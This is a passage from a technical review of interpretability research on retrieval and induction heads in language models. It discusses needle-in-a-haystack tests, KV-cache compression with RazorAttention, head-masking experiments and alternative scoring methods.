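There is good evidence that heads in a large model match several tokens at once. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. For each earlier token, he counted how many of the tokens just before it matched the most recent tokens of the text, then compared the attention it received with the head's average attention at that distance. With all heads pooled, tokens that followed a one-token match received 1.7 times the average, those that followed a two-token match 3.8 times, and those that followed a longer match 4.6 times.

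Oskin also searched for the heads whose attention best predicts what the model will write. His rule finds the earlier occurrence of the current token that a group of heads attends to, then copies the token that followed it. He selected 16 heads using one half of the novels and 16 using the other half. Thirteen heads were in both sets, all in layers 15 to 22. Adding the rule to a simple word-based forecaster raised the forecaster's agreement with the model's top prediction by about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 points for copying from the most recent occurrence.

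Oskin describes these thirteen heads as Wu and colleagues' retrieval heads "seen from the forecasting side". All of them attend more to longer matches. Head 0 of layer 18, for example, gives a token 21 times its average attention after a one-token match and 176 times after a two-token match. For one-token matches, nine heads favour the induction target, some only slightly, and the other four behave more like echo heads. Head 21 of layer 15, for instance, gives 16 times its average attention to an earlier copy of the current token, and 100 times if the token before that copy also matches.

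If these are retrieval heads, most of them are slightly more elaborate induction heads. But Oskin did not compute retrieval scores or mask any heads. The distances were also short, with a median of 72 tokens in one half of the novels and 127 in the other. A model's attention to a distant needle peaked at layer 15, the first layer containing any of the thirteen heads, but Oskin did not check whether those heads were responsible. Match length also does not fully explain which earlier occurrence the heads selected, since their selection agreed with a longest-match rule only about half the time.

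Oskin's needle tests give the view more direct support at long range. Each test included three decoys in the same format as the planted item. When the question named the item by a word from the passage, Mistral-7B answered correctly about nine times in ten at 32,000 tokens, and Llama-3.1-70B did so at 128,000. When the question described the item without sharing any content word with the passage, the models still answered correctly at least nine times in ten at a distance of a thousand tokens, but almost never at 32,000 or 128,000. In his example, a question about "the pet" does not retrieve a distant passage about "the cat". These results would be expected if distant retrieval depended on literal matches.

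Even so, a head that needs a shared word may not be performing induction. It could use the word "cat" in the question to find the passage without following the passage token by token. Oskin also found that when several similar passages compete, the model reads the one that is available while it processes the key word of the question. It does not read a passage that arrives later unless it processes the question again. A pure induction head looks for a new match at every output token, so it should be able to use the late passage. At least part of the selection therefore seems to happen before the answer begins.

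### RazorAttention

Tang, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied the induction view in *RazorAttention*, a method meant to save memory by shrinking the KV cache without discarding information that a user might ask about later. Some earlier methods drop tokens that have received little attention so far. To illustrate the risk, Tang and colleagues added two irrelevant sentences to an 8,000-token document, one giving Mary's favourite number and the other Bob's. A method that dropped tokens by past attention failed on both numbers. Another, which chose what to keep after seeing the first question, got Mary's number right but produced a row of exclamation marks when asked for Bob's.

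RazorAttention instead decides which *heads* need the distant past. For models with rotary embeddings, it works as follows.

1. Generate about 2,500 random tokens and repeat them four times.
2. Measure each head's average attention to the induction target and to the earlier copy of the current token, which gives an induction score and an echo score.
3. Keep the full cache for the top 14% of heads by induction score and the top 1% by echo score. Tang and colleagues call these the retrieval heads.
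4. In every other head, keep only the first four tokens, which serve as attention sinks, and the most recent ones: 4,000 tokens or a fifth of the input, whichever is more.
5. Replace the tokens dropped from each trimmed head with one "compensation token", whose key and value are the averages of the dropped keys and values.

If a head drops $N_d$ tokens, and $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{v}$ are the averages, its output for a query $q$ is

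$$\frac{N_d\, e^{q^\top \hat{k}}\,\hat{v} + \sum_{n\ \text{kept}} e^{q^\top k_n} v_n}{N_d\, e^{q^\top \hat{k}} + \sum_{n\ \text{kept}} e^{q^\top k_n}} .$$

The compensation token counts once for each token it replaces. On a long input, 15% of the heads keep their full cache and the other 85% keep about a fifth of theirs, so the total cache shrinks to 32% of its original size.

The selection uses no needles, questions or meaningful text, yet the chosen heads are nearly enough for the needle test. Tang and colleagues varied the share of induction heads with a full cache in Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, always adding 1% echo heads:

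| Induction heads with a full cache | Needle accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | 69.54% |
| 8% | 78.40% |
| 11% | 84.55% |
| 14% | 86.59% |
| All heads untrimmed | 87.05% |

The method also barely changed scores on LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks. The average fell from 36.03 to 35.87 for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and from 46.15 to 45.97 for the 72-billion-parameter version. Trimming every head to the attention sinks and recent tokens lowered the averages to 17.00 and 22.29.

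A control with random heads shows that the choice of heads matters, though the size of the effect is uncertain. On one set of document questions, Qwen1.5-7B scored 46.94 with every head's cache intact. The conference paper reports 46.66 with the chosen 15% intact, 38.33 with a random 15%, and 37.36 with none. The preprint, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2024), reports 45.48, 40.7 and 40.81 for the same three conditions. The conference paper's 46.66 may include the benefit of compensation tokens, because the paper gives an identical score elsewhere for the complete method. The preprint's gap of about 5 points between chosen and random heads is therefore the safer estimate. In both versions, keeping random heads scored about the same as keeping none, so the induction probe must find many of the heads that long documents require.

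These results are the best practical evidence for the view, but they show only that the chosen heads are sufficient when combined with the rest of the method, not that retrieval heads are induction heads. Fifteen percent of the heads is about three times the share that Wu and colleagues found with a retrieval score above 0.1. A set that large could contain nearly all the retrieval heads along with many induction heads that play no part in the needle test. If the heads with the highest induction scores were the retrieval heads, keeping the top 5% should have come close to the full score, but it fell 17.5 points short.

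The real shortfall for distant needles is probably larger, because every trimmed head can still read the recent part of the input. If the test spread needle depths evenly through the text and input lengths evenly up to 32,000 tokens, roughly 40% of the needles would lie within that recent part and could be read however few heads kept a full cache. Longer inputs also seem to require more heads. For a test at about a million tokens with GLM-9B-1M, Tang and colleagues kept 28% of heads as induction heads and 2% as echo heads.

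Without compensation tokens, needle accuracy fell clearly even though the chosen heads kept their full caches. This complicates the result less than it might seem to, because one averaged token can hardly carry the needle. In an input of 32,000 tokens, each trimmed head drops about 25,600, and a needle of 20 tokens would make up less than a tenth of a percent of the average. More likely, the compensation token keeps the output of the trimmed heads near its usual level, so that later layers receive roughly the input they saw in training.

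The probe alone does not show what the chosen heads have in common. Each repeat lies 2,500 tokens after the last, so only a head that can attend that far back can pass. As with any induction test on random tokens, a head that normally searches by meaning could also pass. Tang and colleagues list how retrieval heads operate on long inputs as an open question.

### Why echo heads matter

Echo heads are hard to reconcile with the simple version of the view. Echoing does not raise a head's retrieval score, but when Tang and colleagues stopped protecting the 1% of heads with the highest echo scores in Llama-2-7B-80K (about ten of 1,024), needle retrieval became much worse. They show this result in a pair of heat maps and give no overall number.

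Tang and colleagues, citing Olsson and colleagues, suggest that induction heads may depend on echo heads. Olsson and colleagues describe a mechanism they saw in GPT-2, pointer arithmetic, in which the earlier of two heads behaves like an echo head. RoPE rules out this mechanism in Llama-2, so the explanation does not apply there in that form.

Echo heads might also help a later induction head form a more specific query. By the middle layers, the vector at an earlier "in" contains information about the surrounding text as well as the word itself. An echo head could copy some of this information to the current position, where the induction head could use it. Oskin's strongest echo-type head is in layer 15 and his strongest induction-type head is in layer 18, so they are in the order this would require, but nobody has shown that the two are connected. If they are, a circuit of several heads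 performs the retrieval, and the retrieval score detects only its last step.

### What happens without induction heads

RazorAttention preserves the heads with high induction scores. When Bajaj and colleagues removed such heads, models that had clearly preferred the word that followed a repeated word's earlier occurrence showed a weaker preference for it.

They also tested deliberate copying. The prompt contained ten lists of 14 letters in random order. A copy followed each of the first nine lists, and the model had to write the tenth copy itself. Most letters occur in several of the lists with different letters after them, so the model has to continue from the right occurrence. Mistral and Gemma did not learn the task reliably. For Llama and Qwen, Bajaj and colleagues measured how often a model followed one letter with the correct next one:

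| Model | Nothing masked | 50 induction heads | 50 random heads | 100 induction heads | 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

When 50 retrieval heads were masked, both instruction-tuned models lost most or all of their ability to copy in order, while masking 50 random heads did little harm. The difference was smaller in base Llama, where results also varied widely between prompts. Masking 100 heads provides little evidence about induction, because masking random heads was nearly as destructive as masking retrieval heads in most of the models, and more destructive in the instruction-tuned Qwen.

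Heads ranked on matches 1,000 tokens back also matter in the repeated-word test, where the distance is 250 tokens, and in copying a list, where it is about a dozen. This is some support for the view that distance makes no difference, but all these distances are short compared with those in a needle test, which Bajaj and colleagues did not run. Their results also show that induction competes with other behaviour. In base Mistral, the most likely continuation of a repeated word was the same word again, consistent with an echo head. After instruction tuning, the most likely continuation was the word that had followed it earlier. Masking 100 random heads in the base model produced the same shift.

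A model that can no longer copy text literally may still retrieve the information in it. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish induction heads that copy single tokens from "concept" induction heads that copy whole words or phrases as units. When they masked the token-level heads, models paraphrased passages that they would otherwise have copied word for word. The token-level heads were vital for copying nonsense, which has no meaning to paraphrase. A needle about sandwiches has a meaning, so a model might retrieve it without token-level induction. This limits the claim that retrieval *is* token-by-token induction, although Feucht and colleagues still count concept heads as induction heads.

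Olsson and colleagues similarly stretch the term "induction head". In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found a head that attended from a sentence in one language to the matching next word in another. On repeated random tokens, the same head had a prefix-matching score of 0.85, higher than the 0.75 of a head that copied literally. Another induction head matched lines by category. When it processed a line about a month and an animal, it attended to earlier lines of that type, with about 65% of its attention on correct positions. A defender of the induction view can use such examples to explain retrieval by meaning as well, but then calling retrieval heads induction heads no longer predicts much about what they match.

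### Models with a built-in copying head

A different test is to give a model another way to copy and see whether it still develops induction heads. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a copying head beside the output layer of a transformer. This head compares a query from the model's final vector with a key for every position in the context. The resulting weights $\alpha_t(\tau)$ add up to one over the positions $\tau$. The probability it gives to a token $v$ is the total weight on the places where $v$ occurs:

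$$p_{\text{copy}}(v) = \sum_{\tau \le t,\; x_\tau = v} \alpha_t(\tau).$$

The model mixes this with its ordinary prediction,

$$p(v) = (1-\lambda_t)\,p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda_t\,p_{\text{copy}}(v),$$

and learns from normal next-token training when to raise $\lambda_t$ and copy. To predict "sandwich", the copying head has to put its weight on an earlier "sandwich". That is where an induction head attends after "a", and it is also the behaviour that the retrieval score rewards.

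Godey and Artzi trained models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters with and without an added copying head. They then gave the 1.7-billion-parameter models a random sequence repeated once and counted the ordinary attention heads with an induction score above 0.3. At a total length of 128 tokens, the models with a copying head had 4 such heads, and the standard models had 13 to 15. Despite having fewer such heads, the models with a copying head and at least some full-attention layers predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length. At 2,048 tokens, the standard full-attention model had a loss of 13.8, worse than the 10.8 of a uniform guess over the vocabulary.

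The same addition improved retrieval of a needle, a seven-digit number placed in 1,000 to 64,000 tokens of filler, up to 16 times the pretraining length. Average accuracy rose from 49.7% to 54.8% with full attention and from 58.2% to 83.6% in a hybrid. In a model whose ordinary heads could attend only 256 tokens back, it rose from 14.3% to 99.4%. The copying head must have done nearly all the distant retrieval in that model, because the other heads had no direct access to the needle. Its query-key product contains no rotary term, so the match itself did not weaken with distance.

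One component can therefore do the work of both induction heads and retrieval heads, over short and long distances. The drop in the number of induction heads also suggests that standard models develop many of them because they need some way to copy. Both findings support a close relationship between the two kinds of head. But the copying head takes its queries and keys from the last layer, after the whole network has processed the text, so it could match on meaning as easily as on repeated tokens. Its design doesn't require it to follow the literal induction rule.

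Godey and Artzi attribute most of the training benefits to a better path for gradients around the output layer, which normally discards much of the training signal. When they blocked gradients from the copying head to the rest of the model, most of the gains disappeared. Models that read text as bytes, with a vocabulary of only 257, did not benefit. The change in how the network learned may therefore account for some of the missing induction heads. Godey and Artzi did not compute retrieval scores for the ordinary heads, so it is unknown whether retrieval heads also became rarer, as they should have if they are the same as induction heads.

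## The view that retrieval heads are a separate kind that searches by meaning

Some researchers think retrieval heads search by meaning instead of by matching repeated words. They agree that a retrieval head, like an induction head, copies the token it attends to. But while an induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the last few words, they think a retrieval head attends to the information needed to answer the question.

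### How its supporters state the difference

Wu and colleagues call retrieval heads "closely connected" to induction heads but deny that they merely rediscovered them. The conference version of their paper gives three differences:

- **Scale.** They say that Olsson and colleagues concentrated on transformers with fewer than a billion parameters, whereas their own models have 7 to 34 billion.
- **Task.** Olsson and colleagues studied in-context learning. Most of Wu and colleagues' tests are zero-shot, meaning that the prompt asks a question without giving worked examples, and they concern factual accuracy, document questions and written reasoning.
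- **Function.** Retrieval heads redirect information from the context "without directly executing inference programs". The paper doesn't define this phrase. It presumably refers to working out a rule from examples, as when a prompt lists English words with their French translations and the model continues the list.

The first two differences describe what the researchers studied, not what the heads do. Large models can have induction heads, and some of Olsson and colleagues' examples come from a model with 13 billion parameters. A needle test has no worked examples, but its input contains the text that the answer repeats, which is all an induction head needs. The third difference does concern the heads, but a basic induction head doesn't infer a rule either.

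*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* distinguishes the two more clearly. It describes an induction head as responding to a repeated token and predicting its successor, and a retrieval head as copying a "semantically required span" to answer a query, so the two "need not coincide". These are different triggers for copying, but the paper's test can't separate them. The needle reads "The secret passphrase is", followed by five random characters, and the question is "What is the secret passphrase?", so the span needed for the answer also follows the repeated words.

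Paraphrasing might better distinguish retrieval heads from induction heads, since literal induction can't turn "crystal-clear" into "limpid". Wu and colleagues report that retrieval heads are active when a model paraphrases. In their example, about the crystal-clear waters of "Virelia's Crescent Lake", the model wrote of limpid waters and kept the lake's name with 100 random heads masked, but described a cascade at "Vire's Crest" and "Vanderite's plateaus" with 100 retrieval heads masked. Feucht and colleagues found that models could still paraphrase after losing their token-level induction heads. Together, these results suggest that retrieval heads do more than token-level induction, but the clearest damage in Wu and colleagues' example is to an invented name, which the model could get right only by copying.

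### The first token and the common word

Two steps in an ordinary needle test are difficult for a head that matches only the last token. The first is producing the first token of the answer. Suppose the model starts its answer to the San Francisco question with "eat", and the last token of the prompt is a colon, perhaps after the word "Answer". No colon comes before "eat" in the needle, so induction alone would not make the head attend there. Some other mechanism has to find the needle for this first token.

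A defender of the induction view can reply that the model may restate the question first, which gives an induction head text to match to the needle. Even if the model answers directly, an induction head could match "San Francisco" while the model reads the question, and add information from the needle to the vectors at that position. A later head could use that information to find the answer's first token.

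Nobody has traced this route in full, but it fits Oskin's finding that the model reads whichever of several similar passages is available while it processes the key word of the question. In tests with three decoys, Mistral-7B gave the code from the right passage in 75 of 81 cases when that passage became visible to its heads just before the key word, and in none of 81 when it became visible just after.

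His results without decoys are less consistent. In one set-up, the model again failed every time (0 of 28) if the passage became visible after the key word. In another, it gave the right code in 8 of 16 tests even when only the position that predicts the first digit could attend to the passage. A model can therefore sometimes find the first token from that position alone, provided there are no decoys.

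The other difficult step comes after a common word. Once the model has written "eat a", the head must attend to "sandwich" in the needle. In 50,000 tokens of English essays, "a" occurs hundreds of times. Suppose it occurs 500 times, and the query-key product, after scaling, is higher by $s$ at the right successor than at the other 499. If the head ignores all other tokens, the right one gets the share

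$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+499}.$$

A head that matches only "a" has $s = 0$, so "sandwich" gets 0.2% of its attention. To give "sandwich" half of its attention, the head needs an $s$ of about 6.2, and that increase has to come from something other than the word "a".

It could be a longer literal match, since "to eat a" may occur only once in the whole input. Oskin's heads favour longer matches, but perhaps not by enough. Even the sharpest gave only about 8 times as much attention after a two-token match as after a one-token match, and matches of three or more tokens did not raise its attention further. At that ratio, "sandwich" would get less than 2% of the attention in this example. It would still rank first, and so count towards the head's retrieval score, but the head would write very little of "sandwich" into the stream. Oskin's figures are averages over ordinary prose, and the same head may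 well be sharper when the model is reciting a passage.

Both difficulties concern what the query and key contain. Let $t_m$ be the part of the current vector that identifies the last token and $c_m$ the rest, which may include the question and the topic. At an earlier position, let $p_n$ be the record of the preceding token and $c_n$ the rest. Leaving out the rotation, the product is

$$q_m^\top k_n = t_m^\top M p_n + c_m^\top M c_n + \text{cross terms}, \qquad M = W_Q^\top W_K .$$

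A basic induction head relies on the token term, $t_m^\top M p_n$, while a head that searches purely by meaning relies on the context term, $c_m^\top M c_n$. The token term does not favour the needle at the first needle token, and after "a" it favours hundreds of positions equally, so in both cases the head needs the context term to attend to the right position. But the context term can also reflect literal matches between earlier words, and a single head could use both terms.

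### Induction heads that use context

Heads that pass the induction test in large models use context. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that in large, widely used models, these heads match in a "fuzzy" way, much as Olsson and colleagues had proposed. Blocking only their induction attention pattern hurt learning from examples about as much as, or more than, masking the whole heads.

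Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, examined a group of induction heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. They repeated a phrase from *Richard III* seven times, so that every token had several earlier successors. One head attended most to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third to all of them about equally. When they scrambled the words of the third repetition, two heads almost stopped attending to it, although it contained the same tokens.

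Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, made this into a controlled test. They put eight random tokens in four orders and repeated each order eight times in a shuffled sequence. A token's successor depends on the order, so a model must recognise which order it is in to predict the next token. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters all learned to do this from the input alone.

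The researchers selected induction heads with the usual test on repeated random tokens. Some, in earlier layers, attended to any successor of the current token. Others, in later layers, learned to attend to the successor from the matching order. Masking all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models' performance to chance and severely reduced the largest model's, while masking an equal number of other heads did little harm. The same circuit appeared in models from the Gemma, Llama, SmolLM and Qwen3 families.

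They also found where one of these heads gets its context by masking a head in layer 13 of Qwen2.5-1.5B that attends one token back. An induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to successors of the current token, but it almost completely lost its preference for the right order. The masked head therefore can't have been the only source of information about the preceding token. It also seems to pass on context that earlier heads collected, so a chain of heads, each reading one token back, can carry information over a longer stretch.

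In this artificial task, the context is still a string of identical tokens. A second test used 16 English sentences, each in two versions with the order of the options reversed. One mentions San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then ends "After seeing the Alamo, I realized how much I liked San". The repeated word "Alamo" points to "Antonio". Another mentions New York and New Orleans and ends "Because I love southern cuisine, I decided to visit New". No repeated word favours "Orleans", so a head can only select it by meaning. Across all the sentences, a context-sensitive induction head attended more to the right successor, while an induction head in an early layer divided its attention about evenly between the two options. The published result combines the sentences, so it doesn't show how well the context-sensitive head did when only meaning could help.

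These findings weaken the common-word argument. A head can pass the induction test and still use context to choose among hundreds of occurrences of "a", so no separate kind of head is needed. But passing the test does not show that induction is a head's main function. *Some common confusion about induction heads* gives a counterexample from a study of how a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Heads known as name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it, although "Mary" does not follow "to" in the sentence. Two of these heads still rank in the top 10% on both prefix matching and copying.

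### Retrieval without shared words

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) introduced a fairer test of search by meaning, a needle test in which the question and the needle share no words. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example where the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Answering requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden. The answer is only a name, so finding its first token is nearly the whole task. The model still copies that name from the needle.

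*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, from July 2026, used this test to find heads by what they write. Let $u_y$ be the vector with which the model computes the logit of the answer token $y$. Position $n$ contributes to that logit, through a given head, by

$$\phi_n = a_{m,n}\; u_y^\top W_O W_V\, x_n .$$

The method adds up these contributions over the $L$ tokens of the needle, then subtracts the average contribution of an equally long stretch of the rest of the input, which has $N$ tokens in all:

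$$\text{score} = \sum_{n \in \text{needle}} \phi_n \;-\; \frac{L}{N-L}\sum_{n \notin \text{needle}} \phi_n .$$

It averages the result over the steps at which the model writes a correct answer token. In the paper's example, which uses invented but typical numbers, a head gives 8% of its attention to the word "Kiasma", the name of a museum, and this raises the logit of "Yuki" by 1.3. The retrieval score would not count this, because "Kiasma" is not the token the model writes. The head can still supply the name, because earlier layers may already have added information about Yuki to the vector at "Kiasma".

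The researchers scored heads in six models on inputs of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, then masked the top heads and tested the models on 800 new questions. To mask a head, they replaced its query with a fixed average query, so its attention no longer depended on what information was needed. They measured the word overlap between the models' answers and the correct answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The intact Qwen3-8B scored 0.401.

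| Ranking used to choose heads in Qwen3-8B | 5 heads masked | 50 heads masked |
|---|---|---|
| Logit contribution | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Retrieval score on ordinary needles | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Retrieval score on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Masking random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Masking the top 50 heads by logit contribution also brought the score close to zero in four of the other five models (Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B). In the fifth, Qwen3-32B, the score fell to 0.077. The models could still do simple arithmetic and recall facts such as which country a city is in, so the masking had not disabled them in general.

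To test whether masking any heads that raise the answer's logit would hurt performance, the researchers masked heads whose contribution to the answer came mainly from outside the needle. Performance stayed near its original level, so the effect of masking the top heads depends on their reading from the needle.

The retrieval score misses heads that matter on this test. The highest score of any head fell from 0.97 on ordinary needles to 0.03 on NoLiMa. The paper attributes the whole drop to heads that attend to one word and write another. However, if the score was divided by the needle's length, as in Wu and colleagues' formula, part of the drop would be automatic, because an answer that is just a name can cover only a small part of the needle. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) also warns that strict copying scores may overlook heads that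 retrieve by meaning.

It is less clear that these heads form a separate group. Masking them also lowered performance on the ordinary needle test in five of the six models, though less than on NoLiMa. The paper concludes that the top heads include some that serve both tests and others that matter mainly when the question and the text use different words. On the multi-fact questions of MuSiQue, masking the top 50 heads by logit contribution lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08. But in both Gemma-3 models and OLMo-3.1, masking the heads with the highest ordinary retrieval scores lowered accuracy more.

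Another control replaced each contribution $\phi_n$ with the attention weight alone, keeping the comparison between the needle and the rest. With 50 heads masked, this version left Qwen3-8B at 0.148 and Qwen3-32B at 0.346, so accounting for what heads write helped in those models. The two versions performed about equally in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1. The attention version did better in Gemma-3-27B, where masking its top 20 heads lowered the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for logit contribution. Differences in what heads write therefore can't fully explain why Wu and colleagues' score misses some of them. Part of the problem may be that it counts only the most-attended token and requires an exact match.

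The two views disagree mainly about matching, and this experiment gives only indirect evidence about that. Because the masking changed only the queries, the damage shows that the heads must attend to the right places, but not what their queries match. In Qwen3-8B, the highest-scoring heads are in layers 29 to 34 of 36. By then, earlier layers may have connected Dresden with the opera house, so that a late head needs only a simple match. The scoring method, logit contribution, somewhat favours late heads because it counts only their direct effect on the output. However, a separate test that restored one head's output at a time also placed the most important heads late. The two methods agreed on only two of the top ten heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B, so the evidence is stronger for the group than for any single head. The paper reports no induction scores, and some of these heads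 might be context-sensitive induction heads.

### Choosing among literal matches

The thirteen heads Oskin describes in Mistral-7B show how a head might combine the two kinds of matching. They copy as induction heads do, but often from an earlier occurrence other than the one with the longest match.

In about 10% of the cases where the heads made a prediction, they chose a successor that matched the model's own prediction when the longest-match rule's choice did not. In roughly four fifths of these cases, the token before the chosen occurrence differed from the token before the current one. The heads picked the latest occurrence in only 35 to 40% of these cases. After "to pay the", for example, they picked "to tell the coach" from the same scene of the novel. After "said the", they picked "said my convict to the sergeant", hundreds of tokens earlier.

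Oskin also tried matching by classes of similar words and by a learned measure of similarity over the previous eight tokens. None of his text rules achieved much more than half of the heads' improvement in predicting the model's output. Adding the heads to the best rule gave another 0.9 percentage points. He concludes that the heads choose by content that matching the preceding tokens misses.

Oskin acknowledges that the evidence for this has a built-in bias. A rule that always takes the longest match can disagree with the heads only when they choose an occurrence whose match is shorter or equally long, so we should expect little overlap in these cases. He didn't measure how common such occurrences were among all the candidates. The improvement in prediction is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on selecting cases of disagreement.

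His analysis also considered only earlier occurrences of the current token, so it could not have found a head whose attention doesn't depend on repetition. His measurements suggest that repetition accounts for a limited part of these heads' attention. Excluding attention sinks, eight of the thirteen gave at most 12% of their attention to earlier copies of the current token and the tokens that followed them, while the most induction-like head gave about half. Much ordinary prose contains nothing useful to copy, so these shares might be higher in a needle test.

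These heads don't fully fit either view. They seem to use the token term of the query-key product to favour places where the current word occurred before, and the context term to choose among those places. The context-sensitive induction heads in Qwen2.5 do much the same, although Saanum and colleagues selected them with an induction test and Oskin selected his by how well they predict text. This similarity is the best evidence for joining the two views. An induction head that uses more context and a retrieval head that still benefits from repeated words could be the same head.

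### Search by meaning at a distance

Search by meaning also seems to work best over short distances. Oskin's questions without shared content words, which almost always failed at 32,000 tokens and beyond, show how early the decline begins:

| Distance to the passage | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 95% | 89% | 99% |
| 3,000 tokens | 72% | 61% | 98% |
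| 5,000 tokens | 63% | 44% | 84% |
| 20,000 tokens | not tested | 17% | 75% |
| 32,000 tokens | 7% | not tested | not tested |
| 128,000 tokens | not tested | 9% | 0% |

The experiments with Logit-Contribution Scoring used inputs of up to 5,000 tokens, lengths at which these models can still often find a passage from a description. Wu and colleagues detected retrieval heads on inputs up to ten times as long. The heads that find "Yuki" at 3,000 tokens may therefore fail at 50,000, where the question and the passage may need to share a word. Oskin's three models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may search by meaning over longer distances.

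Poor access to the passage doesn't seem to explain the failure. When Oskin moved the right passage to a position just beyond the most recent 8,000 tokens, with three competing passages, Mistral-7B answered 24 of 25 questions that used the exact word but only 1 of 25 that used a description. Letting the model first write down the name of the thing described raised correct answers from 9 to 56 out of 81 for Mistral-7B at 32,000 tokens, and from 13 to 61 out of 81 for Llama-3.1-8B at 128,000. In these models, a description seems to help with a distant passage mainly by leading the model to a word in the passage.

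## The view that copying is shared among many heads, chosen token by token

When a model answers from a description, it may first write down a name and then find the distant passage, and different heads could handle the two steps. Some researchers question whether a model has a fixed set of retrieval heads at all. They see a list of retrieval heads as an average over a larger pool of copying heads, which do different jobs and become active at different tokens. Wu and colleagues had already noticed that a few heads were always active, while which of the others copied depended on the context.

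### Which heads copy at each token

In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied Wu and colleagues' criteria for a copy to every head at each output token instead of averaging over whole tests. The needle was "The magic word is" followed by a UUID, a random identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits, which the model could not have learned in training. They also ranked the heads by average score and used the top 20 as a fixed set for comparison.

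In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads copied at an average step. The number varied widely (its standard deviation was 7.7), and 238 heads copied at some step or other. That total is less surprising than it may seem, because in the models that Wu and colleagues tested, between 27 and 55% of heads copied a needle token at least once. What matters more is how far the active heads at each step differ from the fixed set. Lin and colleagues measure this by Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them:

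$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

It is 0 for sets with nothing in common and 1 for identical sets.

| Model | Heads copying at an average step | Heads copying at some step | Similarity to fixed top 20 | Similarity to fixed top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
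| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The reported similarity of 0.35 corresponds to about 8.6 shared heads, so roughly two thirds of the 13 heads that copy at a typical step are in the fixed top 20. Because the two sets differ in size, their similarity cannot reach 1. Even if all 13 heads were in the top 20, it would be only 13/20, or 0.65.

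The similarity falls to 0.12 for the top 100 heads. These still include most of the active heads, although Lin and colleagues take the low similarity as evidence that even a broad fixed selection leaves most of them out. The union of the two sets contains at least 100 heads, so an average similarity of 0.1236 requires an average overlap of at least 12.36 heads, out of 12.97 active ones. If both averages cover the same steps, the top 100 heads do at least 95% of the copying in Llama-3.1-8B. The same calculation gives at least 89% in Qwen3-8B and about 99% in the other three models. Most of the 238 heads therefore copy very rarely. A fixed list needs more than 20 heads, but 100 are enough to cover nearly all the copying.

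The active heads within the pool change quickly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sets of active heads at consecutive steps have a similarity of 0.28, so five or six of 13 heads stay active from one step to the next. The scoring probably exaggerates this turnover, because it counts a head as inactive as soon as the attention sink gets slightly more attention than the right token, even though the head's output has hardly changed.

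Using a UUID as the needle may also contribute, because short strings of hexadecimal digits can occur more than once in it. The last token may therefore be enough to find the right place to copy from at one step but not at the next. Heads that match different numbers of preceding tokens would then do the copying at different steps, even if all of them were induction heads.

### Is the masking comparison fair?

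To test whether the active heads matter, Lin and colleagues ran each generation step twice. They used the first pass to identify which heads were copying, then discarded its token, masked those heads and had the model generate the token again. In control runs, they masked either the highest-ranked fixed heads or random heads, setting the number to the average number of active heads masked. An answer counted as correct only if it contained the whole UUID. Masking the active heads made Llama-3.1-8B fail at nearly every combination of input length and needle depth, while masking fixed or random heads made it fail at only some.

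This comparison favours the active heads because Lin and colleagues choose them after the first pass has revealed the answer token, and select exactly the heads that attend to it. Only about nine of the top 20 fixed heads are copying at a typical step, so masking 13 fixed heads leaves at least four active heads to supply the token, while masking the active heads leaves none. The number of masked heads also matches only on average. At a step where 25 heads are copying, the experiment masks all 25, but the control still masks about 13. Scoring only exact matches as correct magnifies any difference. If a model got each token of a 20-token string right 90% of the time, it would produce the whole string only 12% of the time.

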